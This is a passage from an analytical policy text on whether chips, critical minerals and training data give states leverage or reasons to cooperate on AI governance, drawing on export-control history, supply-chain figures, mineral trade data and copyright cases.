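The claim that compute is excludable has held up less well. The owner of a chip can keep others from using it, whereas a published algorithm is nearly impossible to take back. Sastry and colleagues recall that the US government tried and failed in the 1970s to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm. US export controls on chips have also had a real effect on Chinese developers. *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (Shan and Patel, 2026) starts from the premise that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek "cannot buy the compute it needs". But Chinese firms had stockpiled more than 10 million foreign HBM stacks before the United States restricted HBM in December 2024, and smugglers have brought in more since.

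Chinese companies can also rent chips that stay abroad. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the *South China Morning Post*, puts this rented capacity at about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The 2027 figure depends on whether the US government lets the rentals continue. Renting weakens an export ban, but it gives the supplier more control over the customer than a sale would, because a cloud company can end a customer's access in minutes, while a chip already in a Chinese data centre is hard to recall.

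Compute can be quantified by counting chips and looking up their specifications, but it is difficult to choose which specifications to use. Epoch AI compared the B300 with Huawei's Ascend 950DT, the best Chinese chip. The B300 does nearly seven times as many operations a second at low precision, but it moves data to and from memory only twice as fast. Training depends more on arithmetic, while generating answers depends more on memory speed, so a rule based on operations alone would understate how well the Chinese chip generates answers.

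The foundry market has become more concentrated since 2024. Sastry and colleagues put the combined share of TSMC and Samsung at 74.3%, and the figures for mid-2026 add up to 78.4%. New suppliers also find it hard to enter because building and equipping a fab takes years.

Ownership of the finished compute is also uneven, at 75% for the United States and 15% for China by the UN Panel's figures. The largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has about 14 times the capacity of Horinger, which is probably among the largest in China. The gap in current production is even wider. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026 and Huawei to make 880,000, less than 4% of Nvidia's total. Much of China's 15% therefore comes from Nvidia chips that its companies bought earlier or obtained in other ways. Without further imports, Huawei and its smaller Chinese rivals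 would have to grow much faster than Nvidia to maintain that share.

### The price of doing without the others

No country carries out every step itself. The United States leads in design but gets its most advanced chips from Taiwan. Taiwan needs machines from the Dutch company ASML and memory from South Korea, and the Netherlands has no fab that could use ASML's best machines to make AI chips.

Moving the whole chip supply chain home would be very expensive. In 2021 the Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chipmakers, estimated that making every major region self-sufficient would take at least $1 trillion in upfront investment and raise chip prices by 35 to 65%. The estimate covers all kinds of chips and predates the AI boom, so it is only a rough guide to the cost today. It also assumes that money is enough, but a country could spend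 the whole sum and still have no EUV machines if ASML did not sell it any.

Among the countries that can buy everything they need, the United States has gone furthest in building up chip production at home. Congress approved about $52 billion for the chip industry in 2022. In March 2025 TSMC raised its planned investment in Arizona to $165 billion, for six fabs, two packaging plants and a research centre. That October, Nvidia presented the first Blackwell wafer made in Arizona, but it still had to be sent to Taiwan for packaging. Once the packaging plants open, the United States could withstand an interruption in Taiwan much better than it can now. It would still need to import machines from the Netherlands and most of its HBM from South Korea.

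China has a stronger reason to try, since it cannot count on buying any of the advanced parts. Its leaders want every layer of AI at home, from chips to applications, an approach that Chan (2026), a researcher at the Brookings Institution, described to a US House committee as "full-stack". Epoch AI's comparison shows how far it has come:

| Step | Leading supplier | Chinese substitute | The gap in 2026 |
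|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia | Huawei | Nearly 7 times less arithmetic per chip |
| Software | Nvidia's CUDA | Huawei's CANN | Years less mature |
| Lithography | ASML's EUV machines | Older machines, with several exposures per layer | No Chinese EUV machine likely until after 2030 |
| Fabrication | TSMC | SMIC | Half as many transistors per square millimetre |
| Memory | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron | CXMT | About two generations behind |

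Huawei will make about a quarter as many chips as Nvidia in 2026, and each has roughly a seventh of the computing power, so its total output of computing power will be about a twenty-fifth of Nvidia's. Of Huawei's estimated 1.5 million chips, some 510,000 rely on stockpiled or smuggled foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Another 750,000 use a slower type of memory that Chinese companies can supply, and only 240,000 contain Chinese HBM. Epoch AI expects the foreign stockpile to run out in 2026. With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei's output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's until 2028.

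The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips from the United States to China in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028 or 2029. This fits Epoch AI's figures. An H200 does about as much arithmetic as an H100, and by 2028 Huawei would be making only around a million H100-equivalents a year from Chinese HBM.

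### Huawei's chips at work

Horinger, one of China's largest AI data centres, probably depends on Taiwanese and Korean parts for most of its capacity, even though a Chinese company designed all its AI chips. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that the site cost $6.4 billion and draws 170 megawatts. Nearly all its chips are Ascend 910Cs, and a teardown of that model found logic dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix.

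The next building should start running in December 2026, probably also with 910Cs. A better test will come around early 2028, when another building should open with the newer Ascend 950. The site would then have an estimated 141,000 H100-equivalents, about an eighth of what Colossus 2 has now.

DeepSeek has provided stronger evidence. In December, TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reported that the company had published the code it uses to run its V4.1 Flash model on Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips. DeepSeek said the system already serves real users at large scale. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *DeepSeek开源昇腾推理代码* (2026), half of all answers begin within 277 milliseconds, and a user receives about 138 tokens a second, much faster than anyone reads. Epoch AI expects three-quarters of the 950DTs made in 2026 to contain Chinese HBM, so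 this service depends far less on foreign parts than Horinger does.

DeepSeek reports that each chip takes in about 930,000 tokens of input a second, but the system has already processed 97.2% of these and kept them in a cache, for example from earlier turns of the same conversation. The chip computes only the remaining 2.8%, or about 26,000 tokens a second. Good software has made up for some of the hardware's weakness, and DeepSeek has now given that software to everyone else who uses Ascend chips.

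Training on Chinese chips is harder, because thousands of chips have to work in sync for weeks. When DeepSeek tried to train an earlier model, R2, on Ascend chips, it could not complete a run even with Huawei's engineers present, and it went back to Nvidia. The delivery company Meituan says it has since trained a model with a trillion parameters on 50,000 Chinese chips. In *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, Cunningham set out to check this claim and others.

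Meituan's account is arithmetically plausible. By the rule of thumb C ≈ 6 × N × D, training such a model on 5 trillion tokens takes about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If each chip sustained 10¹⁴ operations a second, around a tenth of an H100's peak, the 50,000 chips would finish in 70 days. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, which reduces the computation needed. If the account is correct, Chinese engineers have solved much of the problem of keeping so many chips working together, and the remaining problem is a shortage of chips.

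Shan and Patel expect DeepSeek to run mainly on Huawei's hardware and software by 2028 or even 2027. But Shilov (2026), in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*, reported in September that Huawei had put off selling its AI chips abroad. For now, a government that loses access to American chips cannot simply switch to Chinese ones.

### Leverage, for a few more years

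The chip supply chain gives little support to the argument that shared inputs make international cooperation on AI governance necessary. Even the United States cannot make an advanced AI chip alone, but a state can secure its supply through trade agreements and investments like TSMC's in Arizona, without agreeing to common rules for AI.

The fairness argument is no stronger. It would justify giving a say to a few rich economies, whose companies already earn a great deal from chips, but not to most of the 118 countries that had joined none of the seven initiatives. It would also be awkward for the UN, because Taiwan contributes more to making AI chips than almost anyone else and is not a UN member.

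The chain supports the argument from leverage. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) rely on the chain for a "pause button", a system for stopping training runs above a set amount of compute. They chose each mechanism to act on a chokepoint in chip production, distribution or use. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that states could, in the worst case, stop the production of new AI chips, because only a few fabs, packaging plants and suppliers of memory and machines would have to close. They also think that nobody can currently build a secret fab capable of making such chips.

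Several governments share this leverage, mainly those of the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea. If South Korea kept selling high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to a state that the others had cut off, that state could use it in its own chips, as Huawei did. How quickly a cutoff takes effect depends on the product. A buyer notices missing chips within months, but if ASML stops selling lithography machines, those already installed can keep working for years.

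Stockpiles slow the effect further. China's reserve of HBM lasted for about two years after the ban. In the repeated game from the previous section, a threat to cut off chips lowered the bar for cooperation from a δ of 0.5 to 0.36. That assumed the loss would begin in the round after the breach. If a stockpile covers the first two of those rounds, the condition for keeping the rule becomes

4δ + 1.5δ³ ≥ 2

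and the bar rises to 0.46. Most of the threat's value has gone, although the eventual loss in each round is as large as before. An agreement that relied on such a threat would therefore need limits on how many chips and how much memory each member could store.

Memory is likely to be the first chokepoint to weaken. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory in 2026 as Huawei can get from Chinese manufacturers, but expects that ratio to fall to 11 in 2028. The chokepoint in advanced fabrication should last until at least 2030, because SMIC lacks EUV machines. TSMC and Nvidia will also keep improving, so Huawei's chips would remain three to four years behind.

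Some of the technology for an agreement may not be ready before this period ends. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites an estimate that compute meters built into chips would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to spread widely enough. If work began now, they would be in general use between 2032 and 2034, when China may already have its own EUV machines. Governments that want to use the leverage before then would have to start with simpler methods, such as chip registries and inspections.

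How long the leverage lasts also depends on what a government wants to prevent. If it wants to keep another state from catching up with the leaders, the gap in chip production matters, and that gap will probably stay large beyond 2030. Even on optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory, Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, at most 18% of what Nvidia is likely to produce in 2028. An agreement to keep every state below a fixed amount of compute is more fragile, because Huawei's 2030 output would equal between half and four-fifths of Nvidia's output for 2026. By 2030, China could probably train models at today's largest scale with its own chips, and with better algorithms it would need fewer of them.

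## Critical minerals and other materials

The United States and its allies can withhold advanced chips from China, and China can withhold some of the materials that go into those chips. As the repeated game showed, an agreement on AI is more likely to last if both sides have something to withhold. The strength of China's threat depends on who produces these materials and how quickly buyers could replace them.

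### Materials and producers

The table gives 2025 production shares for seven materials that chip factories and data centres need. The share for rare-earth refining comes from the International Energy Agency (IEA). The others are based on the 2026 summaries of the US Geological Survey (USGS), which collects mineral statistics for the American government.

| Material | Use in AI hardware | Main producers |
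|---|---|---|
| Gallium | Lasers for optical links, power converters | China, 99% |
| Germanium | Glass of optical fibres | China, share unknown |
| Rare earths | Magnets in cooling fans and hard disks, amplifiers for long fibres | China, 69% of mining and 85% of refining |
| Copper | Power cables, wiring in servers and chips | Chile, 23% of mining; China, 48% of refining |
| High-purity quartz | Crucibles for melting silicon | United States, share unknown |
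| Helium | Cooling wafers during manufacture | United States, 43%; Qatar, 33% |
| Neon | Lasers in older lithography machines | United States, 14%; no figures for other countries |

Quartz, helium and neon are used to make chips but do not end up in them. To make wafers, manufacturers melt silicon in a quartz crucible and slowly pull out a single crystal. Impurities from the crucible can spoil the crystal. According to *Quartz (High-Purity and Industrial Cultured Crystal)* (Goodin, 2026), two companies around Spruce Pine, North Carolina, supply quartz that is more than 99.999% pure, and most users have no economic substitute. In April 2025 China announced large deposits of its own, but the first tests found at least twice as many impurities. The United States may therefore have a chokepoint, although nobody publishes the production figures that would confirm it.

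Neon matters because older lithography machines, which use it, still print most layers of an advanced chip. Producers extract it from the air, so no country has a natural monopoly. Goodin (2026) notes in *Helium and Rare Gases* that the war between Russia and Ukraine still limits supply from both countries.

### Why refining matters more than ore

A country can have plenty of ore and still depend on others to refine it. According to figures in Flanagan's *Copper* (2026), Chile mines almost three times as much copper as China, but China refines about eight times as much as Chile. The gap is wider for cobalt. *China retains dominance of critical raw material production* (2026), from BOFIT, the Bank of Finland's research institute on emerging economies, puts China's share of cobalt refining at 76%, although China mines only a few per cent of the ore.

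Johnston (2026) reports in *Rare Earths* that the United States mined 42,400 tonnes of rare earths in 2021 and exported about as much, mostly as ore and simple compounds. It imported more than 95% of the refined compounds and metals that its industry used. That share fell to 67% in 2025 as American companies began to process more of the ore at home. The country still depends entirely on imports for heavy rare earths such as terbium and dysprosium, which no American company separated on a sustained commercial scale in 2025, according to Johnston (2026) in *Rare Earths (Heavy)*.

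Rare earths are hard to refine because they occur together and are chemically almost identical. A plant dissolves the ore and passes it through hundreds of tanks of solvent, each of which separates the elements only slightly. The ore often contains radioactive thorium, which remains in the waste. China's advantage is partly its lower prices. The United States led world production until the 1980s, and *AI Governance and the Geopolitics of Extraction* attributes its decline to Chinese subsidies, cheap labour and lax environmental rules.

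Closing the gap takes time as well as money. The IEA's *Global Critical Minerals Outlook 2026* (2026) estimates that a refinery outside the leading country costs between 20% and more than 150% more to build and about 50% more to run. Only one company outside China sells the equipment for one important step in making rare-earth magnets, reportedly at more than ten times the Chinese price. Engineers then need time to adjust the process until its output is pure enough for high-tech customers.

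Gallium is not mined on its own. Refineries recover it as a by-product, mostly from bauxite, the ore of aluminium, which contains about 50 grams of gallium per tonne. *Gallium* (Schnebele, 2026) gives American industry's reported consumption as 19 tonnes a year, the amount contained in about 380,000 tonnes of bauxite. Even a plant that recovered only a tenth of the gallium in its ore could supply this from 3.8 million tonnes of bauxite, which a large aluminium-oxide refinery can process in a year. China's 99% share is therefore due much more to its having installed recovery equipment than to its ore supply.

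A country that dominates the mining of an ore can still gain leverage from it. The Democratic Republic of the Congo, the largest cobalt producer, restricted cobalt exports in 2025, and prices rose by around 130% by early 2026, according to the IEA.

### China's export controls, 2023 to 2026

In August 2023 China began requiring export licences for gallium and germanium, in response to American controls on chips. In December 2024 the United States tightened those controls and sanctioned 140 Chinese companies. China then banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States.

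In April 2025, after President Trump raised tariffs on Chinese goods, China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths: samarium, gadolinium, terbium, dysprosium, lutetium, scandium and yttrium. In October it added europium, holmium, erbium, thulium and ytterbium. It also extended the rules to goods that foreign companies make with Chinese rare earths or Chinese processing technology, much as the United States does with chips. China's Commerce Ministry said it would decide case by case on exports for the most advanced chips and for AI research with potential military uses.

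Trump and President Xi Jinping met in South Korea soon afterwards, and in November 2025 China suspended the October rules until 10 November 2026 and, separately, the ban on gallium, germanium and antimony until 27 November 2026. It left the April licensing controls in place. According to USGS (2026), the American government said that new general licences would in effect remove these controls, but they were still in force in December 2025, when only selected exporters had received general licences.

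China extended both suspensions in November 2026. On 9 November it extended the pause on the October rules to 10 January 2027 (AsiaOne, *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*, 2026). *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months* (Fitzgerald, 2026) describes this as part of a trade truce that both governments formalised before another expected meeting of the two presidents. On 24 November China extended the suspension of the ban to 27 January 2027, but exports to American military users remain forbidden, according to the state-run Global Times (*China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals*, 2026). The April licences were still in force on 1 December (Global Rift, *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10*, 2026).

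An American buyer therefore knows the rules only until January. China has also kept up pressure on companies trying to replace Chinese supplies. In June 2026 it put ten American firms on its export control list, and BOFIT reports that they included MP Materials, which runs the only American rare-earth mine.

### Effects on prices and supply

Even in China, the price of gallium rose 75%, from $240 per kilogram in June 2023 to $420 in October 2024, according to USGS's *Gallium* (2025). Prices abroad later rose much further. By 2026 European buyers were paying about five times the Chinese price for gallium, terbium and dysprosium, and almost three times for germanium, according to the IEA.

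The ban on sales to the United States had mixed results. *Germanium* (Tolcin, 2026) reports that American imports of germanium metal fell by an estimated 67% in 2025, from 21 to 7 tonnes. But imports of germanium dioxide, much of it from Canada, rose from 11 to 17 tonnes, probably because buyers expected new tariffs. Combined imports of the metal and dioxide therefore fell by only a quarter. Imports of gallium metal more than doubled despite the ban, from 11 to 25 tonnes, at a price about 30% higher. Since China makes nearly all primary gallium, much of this metal probably came from China through other countries.

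Licensing seems to have done more than the ban to reduce supply, because it applies to every destination. China exported 36.7 tonnes of germanium metal in the first nine months of 2023, 18.8 tonnes in the same period of 2024 and 7.5 tonnes in 2025. The rare-earth licences of April 2025 had the most visible effect, forcing some carmakers to cut production or stop it temporarily. The IEA estimates that full enforcement of the broader October rules would put $6.5 trillion of yearly production outside China at risk, across all industries.

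Higher gallium prices alone hardly affect AI companies. All the gallium metal that the United States imported in 2025 was worth about $15 million, roughly the price of 375 Nvidia B300 chips. A developer could easily afford many times the usual price, so the threat is getting no gallium at all.

The war with Iran has tested how the chip industry copes with a sudden shortage. It closed the Strait of Hormuz in 2026 and, according to Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026), cut off about 30% of the world's helium. Taiwan was badly exposed, having bought nearly 88% of its rare gases from Qatar in 2025 (Hsiao, 2026, *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch*). By mid-July the United States had become the main helium supplier to Taiwan, South Korea and Japan, according to customs data cited in *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea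 and Japan* (Wang, 2026). Foundries worldwide still earned record revenue in the second quarter.

Governments nevertheless reacted by protecting their own supply. China temporarily banned helium exports on 10 July, which Hsiao (2026), in *China's temporary helium export ban signals fears of a prolonged Middle East*, interprets as a sign that China expected the shortage to last. In October the United States classed helium as a critical material (St. John, 2026, *U.S. classes helium as a critical material for semiconductors*). In Keohane and Nye's terms, chipmakers were sensitive to the loss of Qatari helium but much less vulnerable to it because, unlike buyers of Chinese gallium, they had another large producer to turn to.

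They could, however, prepare for a cut-off. The IEA estimates that stockpiling 11 high-risk materials for all countries outside the dominant supplier would have a net cost of less than $900 million a year. Diversifying the supply of magnet rare earths would cost around $60 billion over a decade, less than half of what TSMC plans to invest in Arizona. China's share of rare-earth refining has fallen from over 90% in 2023 to 85%, and the IEA expects it to reach 70% by 2035 if companies complete their planned projects on time, which would no longer be a near monopoly by Fishman's test. China therefore has real leverage, but other countries could escape it at a lower cost than China could escape its dependence on ASML's machines.

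So far China has used this leverage to bargain over tariffs and chip controls. Each side has suspended measures against the other, which is some evidence that mutual dependence can restrain both. But the bargain covers trade and has to be renewed every few months, and neither government has offered to lift its controls in return for limits on AI.

### Minerals as a means of governing AI

AI accounts for a small share of demand for most of these materials. Nvidia will make about six million AI chips in 2026, enough for some 83,000 of its 72-chip racks, and each rack weighs about 1.4 tonnes. Even if the racks were solid copper, they would use only 0.4% of the 29 million tonnes that the world refines in a year. Data centres need more copper for power and cooling, but they are only one part of American construction, which uses 42% of the country's copper and includes a great many houses. Controlled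 atmospheres, fibre optics and all semiconductors together account for 17% of American helium use. Integrated circuits account for a much larger share of gallium use, at 73%, but these include circuits for radar and telephone networks.

A government that withheld such materials to slow AI would therefore harm other industries first, as the carmakers' stoppages show. Licences for particular uses could reduce the damage, and China attempted this in its October rules for advanced chips and military AI. But the exporter has to rely largely on what the buyer declares. A magnet for a data-centre fan contains the same elements as one for a car, and nobody can tell from the gallium or copper in a finished chip whether it is training a dangerous model or forecasting the weather.

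Uranium differs from the minerals in AI hardware because enrichment changes the material itself. An inspector who finds uranium enriched to 90% learns something about the weapons its owner could build. A mineral agreement could limit how many chips a country makes, but this would be slow and would badly hurt everyone else who uses the minerals. It could not regulate what a model may do. States that wanted to limit chip production could do so at the chip factories, which are far fewer than mines and make little besides chips.

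### Cooperation on mining itself

Bradshaw and Munro's *AI Governance and the Geopolitics of Extraction* offers a different reason for cooperation, arguing that no country is likely to meet its needs from domestic mines, so countries have to build new supply chains together. If they only look for more ore, they will move the harm from mining to new places. Around Baiyun Obo, a huge Chinese rare-earth mine, journalists found dying crops and livestock and sick residents near an 11-square-kilometre pond of toxic waste. The number of mines in militia territory in Myanmar has risen by more than 40%, and the rare-earth trade, worth $1.4 billion in 2023, may be funding further conflict. Bradshaw and Munro therefore want supply agreements to include labour and environmental standards, with audits and tracing of where minerals come from.

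There is a good economic argument for making such standards international, stronger than the security argument. A country that lets its refineries pollute can sell more cheaply than one that does not, which is partly how China came to dominate. Each government therefore has a reason to keep its standards low unless the others raise theirs. Customers could afford the difference, since the IEA calculates that tripling rare-earth prices would add only 0.1% to the cost of a car.

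But this is a case for governing mines and refineries, and it would be just as strong without AI. The UN has treated the two subjects separately. In September 2024, the same month its Advisory Body on AI published its final report, another panel convened by Guterres proposed a worldwide system for tracing the minerals used in clean energy. Mining countries' claims to a larger share of the profits do not depend on AI either. Bradshaw and Munro also propose cooperation between states that "share common values", which is closer to the plans of the G7 or the American-led Pax Silica group than to global governance.

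The Kimberley Process, which began in 2003 and is the nearest thing to a worldwide mineral regime, shows how hard even this narrower task is. Its members certify that their rough diamonds have not financed rebel movements, and they may trade rough diamonds only with one another. This gave nearly every producing and trading country a reason to join. The trade in conflict diamonds shrank, but the wars in Angola and Sierra Leone, which had supplied many of them, had already ended in 2002. The scheme defines conflict diamonds only as those that finance rebels, so the definition did not apply when Zimbabwe's own security forces killed and beat miners in the Marange diamond fields. Members decide by consensus and have never agreed to widen the definition. Global Witness, one of the groups that had campaigned for the scheme, left it in 2011.

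Conflict-minerals rules put the duty on buyers instead. A 2010 US law requires listed companies to investigate whether their tin, tantalum, tungsten or gold comes from the Democratic Republic of the Congo or its neighbours and has financed armed groups. The European Union has required importers to make similar checks since 2021. AI hardware contains tantalum, so Nvidia files a report under the US law every year. Auditors concentrate on smelters because there are far fewer smelters than mines, and because ore from different places cannot be told apart after smelting.

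Many more companies now know which smelters they buy from. But the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found no evidence by 2024 that the American rule had reduced violence in eastern Congo. That April, the rebel group M23 captured Rubaya, one of the world's largest sources of tantalum. UN experts later reported that smugglers were taking ore from Rubaya to Rwanda, where traders mixed it with local production.

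Other schemes are voluntary. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) publishes guidance on checking suppliers, and members of the Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative disclose what mining companies pay to governments, but neither scheme can stop a shipment. A stricter scheme for gallium or rare earths would need auditors in the refineries, most of which are in China, just as the conflict-minerals rules need auditors in the smelters.

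## Training data from across the world

Minerals pass through a small number of refineries, where an auditor could count them. Training data has no such bottleneck, because anyone with a server can copy a public web page without its author finding out. The closest thing to a refinery is Common Crawl, an American non-profit with about 18 staff that has copied pages from the web since 2008 and lets anyone download them.

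### Where developers get their data

Common Crawl holds more than 300 billion pages, grows by 3 to 5 billion a month and probably contains over 100 trillion tokens, according to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026). It leaves out pages that require a login, so it misses much of social media. It is also full of duplicates, menus and abuse, so developers rarely train on it without filtering it first. *Measuring What the Crawler Sees* (Paris, 2026) lists nine public data sets made this way and traces the web text behind the GPT and Llama models to the same source. Filtering cannot restore pages that the crawler never fetched, so Common Crawl's choices about what to collect affect all of these data sets and models.

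Developers also buy data. In 2024 Google agreed to pay the discussion site Reddit for its users' posts, reportedly about $60 million a year. Contractors in countries such as Kenya, India and the Philippines hire people to label examples and compare models' answers. Companies with popular services also have their users' records. In 2025 Meta began training on European adults' public Facebook and Instagram posts.

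A growing share of training text comes from other models. Longpre, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech, and Video*, traced the sources of nearly 4,000 public data sets. In the text sets, the ratio of model-written text to encyclopedia text rose from less than a thousandth in 2020 to a tenth by 2024.

### What the audits measure

Most leading developers do not publish their training data, so researchers have to work from traces such as web addresses, servers and captions.

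Common Crawl sorts its pages by the ending of their web address. In early 2026, about 30% had a European ending such as .de, 9% an Asian one, 3% a South American one and 0.6% an African one. Another 45% ended in .com or .net and could have come from anywhere. Only 1.6% had a North American ending, but this is a poor measure of the region's share. American sites seldom use their national ending, while sites in countries like Estonia often use theirs, according to *Mapping Languages and Demographics with Georeferenced Corpora* (2020).

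*What's In My Big Data?* (2023) located the servers behind 100,000 random web addresses from each of five training sets. Most were in the United States, and most of the rest were in other English-speaking countries. But the five sets were almost entirely in English, and a server's location doesn't necessarily show where the text was written, since a Kenyan newspaper, for example, can rent an American server.

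A document's language is easier to identify than its country of origin. About 40% of the documents in Common Crawl are in English, against roughly 90% of those Meta used to train Llama 2. *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development* (Takase and Honda, 2026) estimates this share for models whose developers have not disclosed it, by having each model write 100,000 passages without a prompt and identifying the language of each. The method assumes that a model writes in roughly the mix of languages it was trained on. For Llama 2, whose training mix is public, the estimated ranking of languages had a correlation of 0.77 to 0.80 with the true ranking. All the open-weight models compared had a far higher share of English than the web. Much of the narrowing toward English therefore happens after collection, when developers decide which data to keep.

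Image data sets show the same effect. *Where Do Images Come From?* (Basu, Bahl and colleagues, 2026) examined pictures whose captions mention common things such as houses and flags. It used a language model to match place names in the captions to countries, and discarded pictures that did not show the thing mentioned. In three large English-language data sets, the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada accounted for 48% of the pictures that could be matched to a country, Africa for 3.8% and South America for 1.8%. Among pictures with Spanish captions in one of these collections, South America's share was 26.4%. A developer who keeps only pictures with English captions loses most of the available pictures from South America.

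Longpre and colleagues recorded where the organisations that compiled each data set have their headquarters. North American and European organisations compiled the sets containing 93% of the text, while African and South American ones accounted for less than 0.2%. The audit mostly covers data for the later stages of training, and it counts the organisations that compiled the text rather than the people who wrote it.

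In *AtlasNLP*, Nwatu, Amare and colleagues (2026) examined 13,462 records of language data sets from research papers, noting both the country each set represents and the country of the people who made it. For 39 of the 62 countries with enough records to compare, most of the data sets were made without any institution from that country. But only 18% of the records gave clear evidence of which country the data represented.

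### One copy is enough

Sastry and colleagues rated data low on all the properties that make compute governable, and the sizes involved show why. The English part of FineWeb, a filtered version of Common Crawl, contains more than 15 trillion tokens, according to *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026). At about four bytes per token, that is 60 terabytes, which fits on a few large hard disks and can be sent over a ten-gigabit internet connection in about 13 hours. By contrast, ten thousand AI chips in Nvidia's 72-chip racks weigh nearly 200 tonnes and have to travel by truck or plane. The sender of a data set also keeps a copy, so nothing goes missing that would reveal the transfer, and the recipient never needs a second delivery.

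A country that withheld its public text would do little damage anyway. Suppose that every site with a Russian ending, about 4.6% of Common Crawl's pages, disappeared from a training set. A formula that DeepMind researchers fitted to more than 400 training runs in 2022 gives a rough idea of the effect:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

Here L is the model's average error in predicting the next token, and N and D are again the numbers of parameters and training tokens. The other letters are constants, and the researchers put β at about 0.28. If D falls by 4.6%, the last term rises by 1.3%. For a model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens, that term makes up about 5% of the error, so the total error rises by less than 0.1%.

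The loss in Russian itself is much larger than the average. *M-GATE* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.86 between how well models translate into a language and the logarithm of its share of Common Crawl. German scored 0.88 and Fijian 0.29. Maltese is one exception, scoring 0.74 with one of the smallest shares. Takase and Honda similarly found that knowledge of Japanese culture improved with the compute spent on Japanese text, not with total compute. A state could therefore make foreign models worse at its own language, but its own citizens would suffer most.

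In the repeated game, cutting off chips took 1.5 points a round from a state that broke the agreement, which lowered the minimum δ for cooperation from 0.5 to 0.36. A state that loses access to another's text keeps everything it has already copied and misses only new pages. If it loses 0.1 points a round as a result, the minimum δ falls only to 2 / 4.1, or 0.49, so threatening to withhold text does almost nothing to support cooperation. A government that wants to influence foreign models has more to gain by publishing text than by withholding it. The FineWeb collections already contain 118 million articles from the state media of 136 countries.

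A foreign developer cannot simply download data that is kept private, such as a hospital's scans or an online shop's purchase records. But most of the biggest collections of user records belong to American and Chinese companies, so keeping such data private gives no leverage to the countries where most of the users live.

### Laws that meet at the border

Governments regulate data, and their laws overlap. European privacy law can apply to foreign companies that offer services to people in the EU or monitor them there, and it sets conditions for sending personal data abroad. Other governments try to keep certain data within their borders, a policy known as data localisation. Since 2015, Russia has required companies to store Russians' personal data in Russia. China requires a security assessment before a company exports the personal data of more than a million people. In 2025 the United States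 began to prohibit or restrict transfers of bulk health, genetic and location data to China and five other countries.

Which country's copyright law applies generally depends on where the copying takes place. Japan broadly allows copying for data analysis. The EU allows it unless the owner has opted out, with a wider exception for scientific research, and American courts decide case by case whether a use counts as fair use. A developer can therefore train where the law suits it best. The EU's AI Act tries to prevent this by requiring anyone who sells a general-purpose model in the EU to have a policy for respecting opt-outs. The preamble extends the duty to training done abroad.

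All of these laws can apply to a single data set. In 2022 LAION, a German non-profit, published LAION-5B, a list of 5.85 billion captioned links to images that it had found through Common Crawl. Anyone who trains on the data set downloads the images, which creates new copies subject to the law of the place where their computers are.

In Germany, the photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION for copying one of his pictures. A Hamburg court dismissed the case in September 2024 because German law permits copying for scientific research, and an appeal court upheld the result in December 2025. In Britain, the picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, which had trained its image generator on part of LAION's list. Getty dropped its main claim about training because it could not show that the training had happened in Britain. The High Court ruled in November 2025 that the model was not an infringing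 copy, since it does not store the pictures. In California, a judge ruled in August 2024 that a group of artists could proceed with copyright claims against Stability AI.

Privacy law adds further claims. In 2024 Human Rights Watch examined a tiny fraction of LAION's list and found links to 170 photographs of Brazilian children. Brazil's data protection law covers personal data collected in Brazil, even when the processing happens elsewhere. A Hamburg court's ruling that LAION may copy a picture doesn't resolve any privacy claim a child's parents may have in Brazil.

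This supports the necessity argument better than chips or minerals do. No state can decide alone what happens to its citizens' pictures and writing, because the copying takes place abroad. But states have dealt with such conflicts before without common rules for the technology involved. The Berne Convention of 1886 obliges its members to protect foreign authors as they protect their own. In 2019 the EU and Japan recognised each other's privacy protection, which lets personal data move between them. Similar agreements could cover training data and leave each country free to regulate AI systems as it likes.

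### The case for joint rules on data

The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI wanted more than mutual recognition and proposed a global AI data framework. The framework would apply one of the Advisory Body's five guiding principles, that governments should build AI governance "in step with data governance and the promotion of data commons". Data commons are data that a community holds and manages for shared use. The framework would define terms, set standards for the origin and use of training data, supply model contracts, promote cultural and linguistic diversity, and support marketplaces for anonymised data. The Advisory Body suggested that a body such as UNCITRAL, the UN's commission on trade law, should start work on it.

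Such a framework would not have resolved the disagreement between the courts in Hamburg and California over LAION, but its standards for recording origins would still be useful. Most of the records Nwatu and colleagues examined could not be tied to a country, and a developer cannot consult or pay contributors it cannot identify. Common standards would also spare developers from documenting the same data differently for each government. The EU already requires a public summary of the content used to train general-purpose models.

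Pooling data could also bring gains. A model that detects a rare cancer needs scans from more patients than most countries have, and export limits written for other purposes can stop countries from sharing them. Data4SDGs, a partnership that promotes the use of data for development, argues that shared rules are needed because models consume data faster than people produce it. However, small groups of countries can obtain such gains without the rest of the UN. Two health ministries, for example, can agree between themselves on the use of scans.

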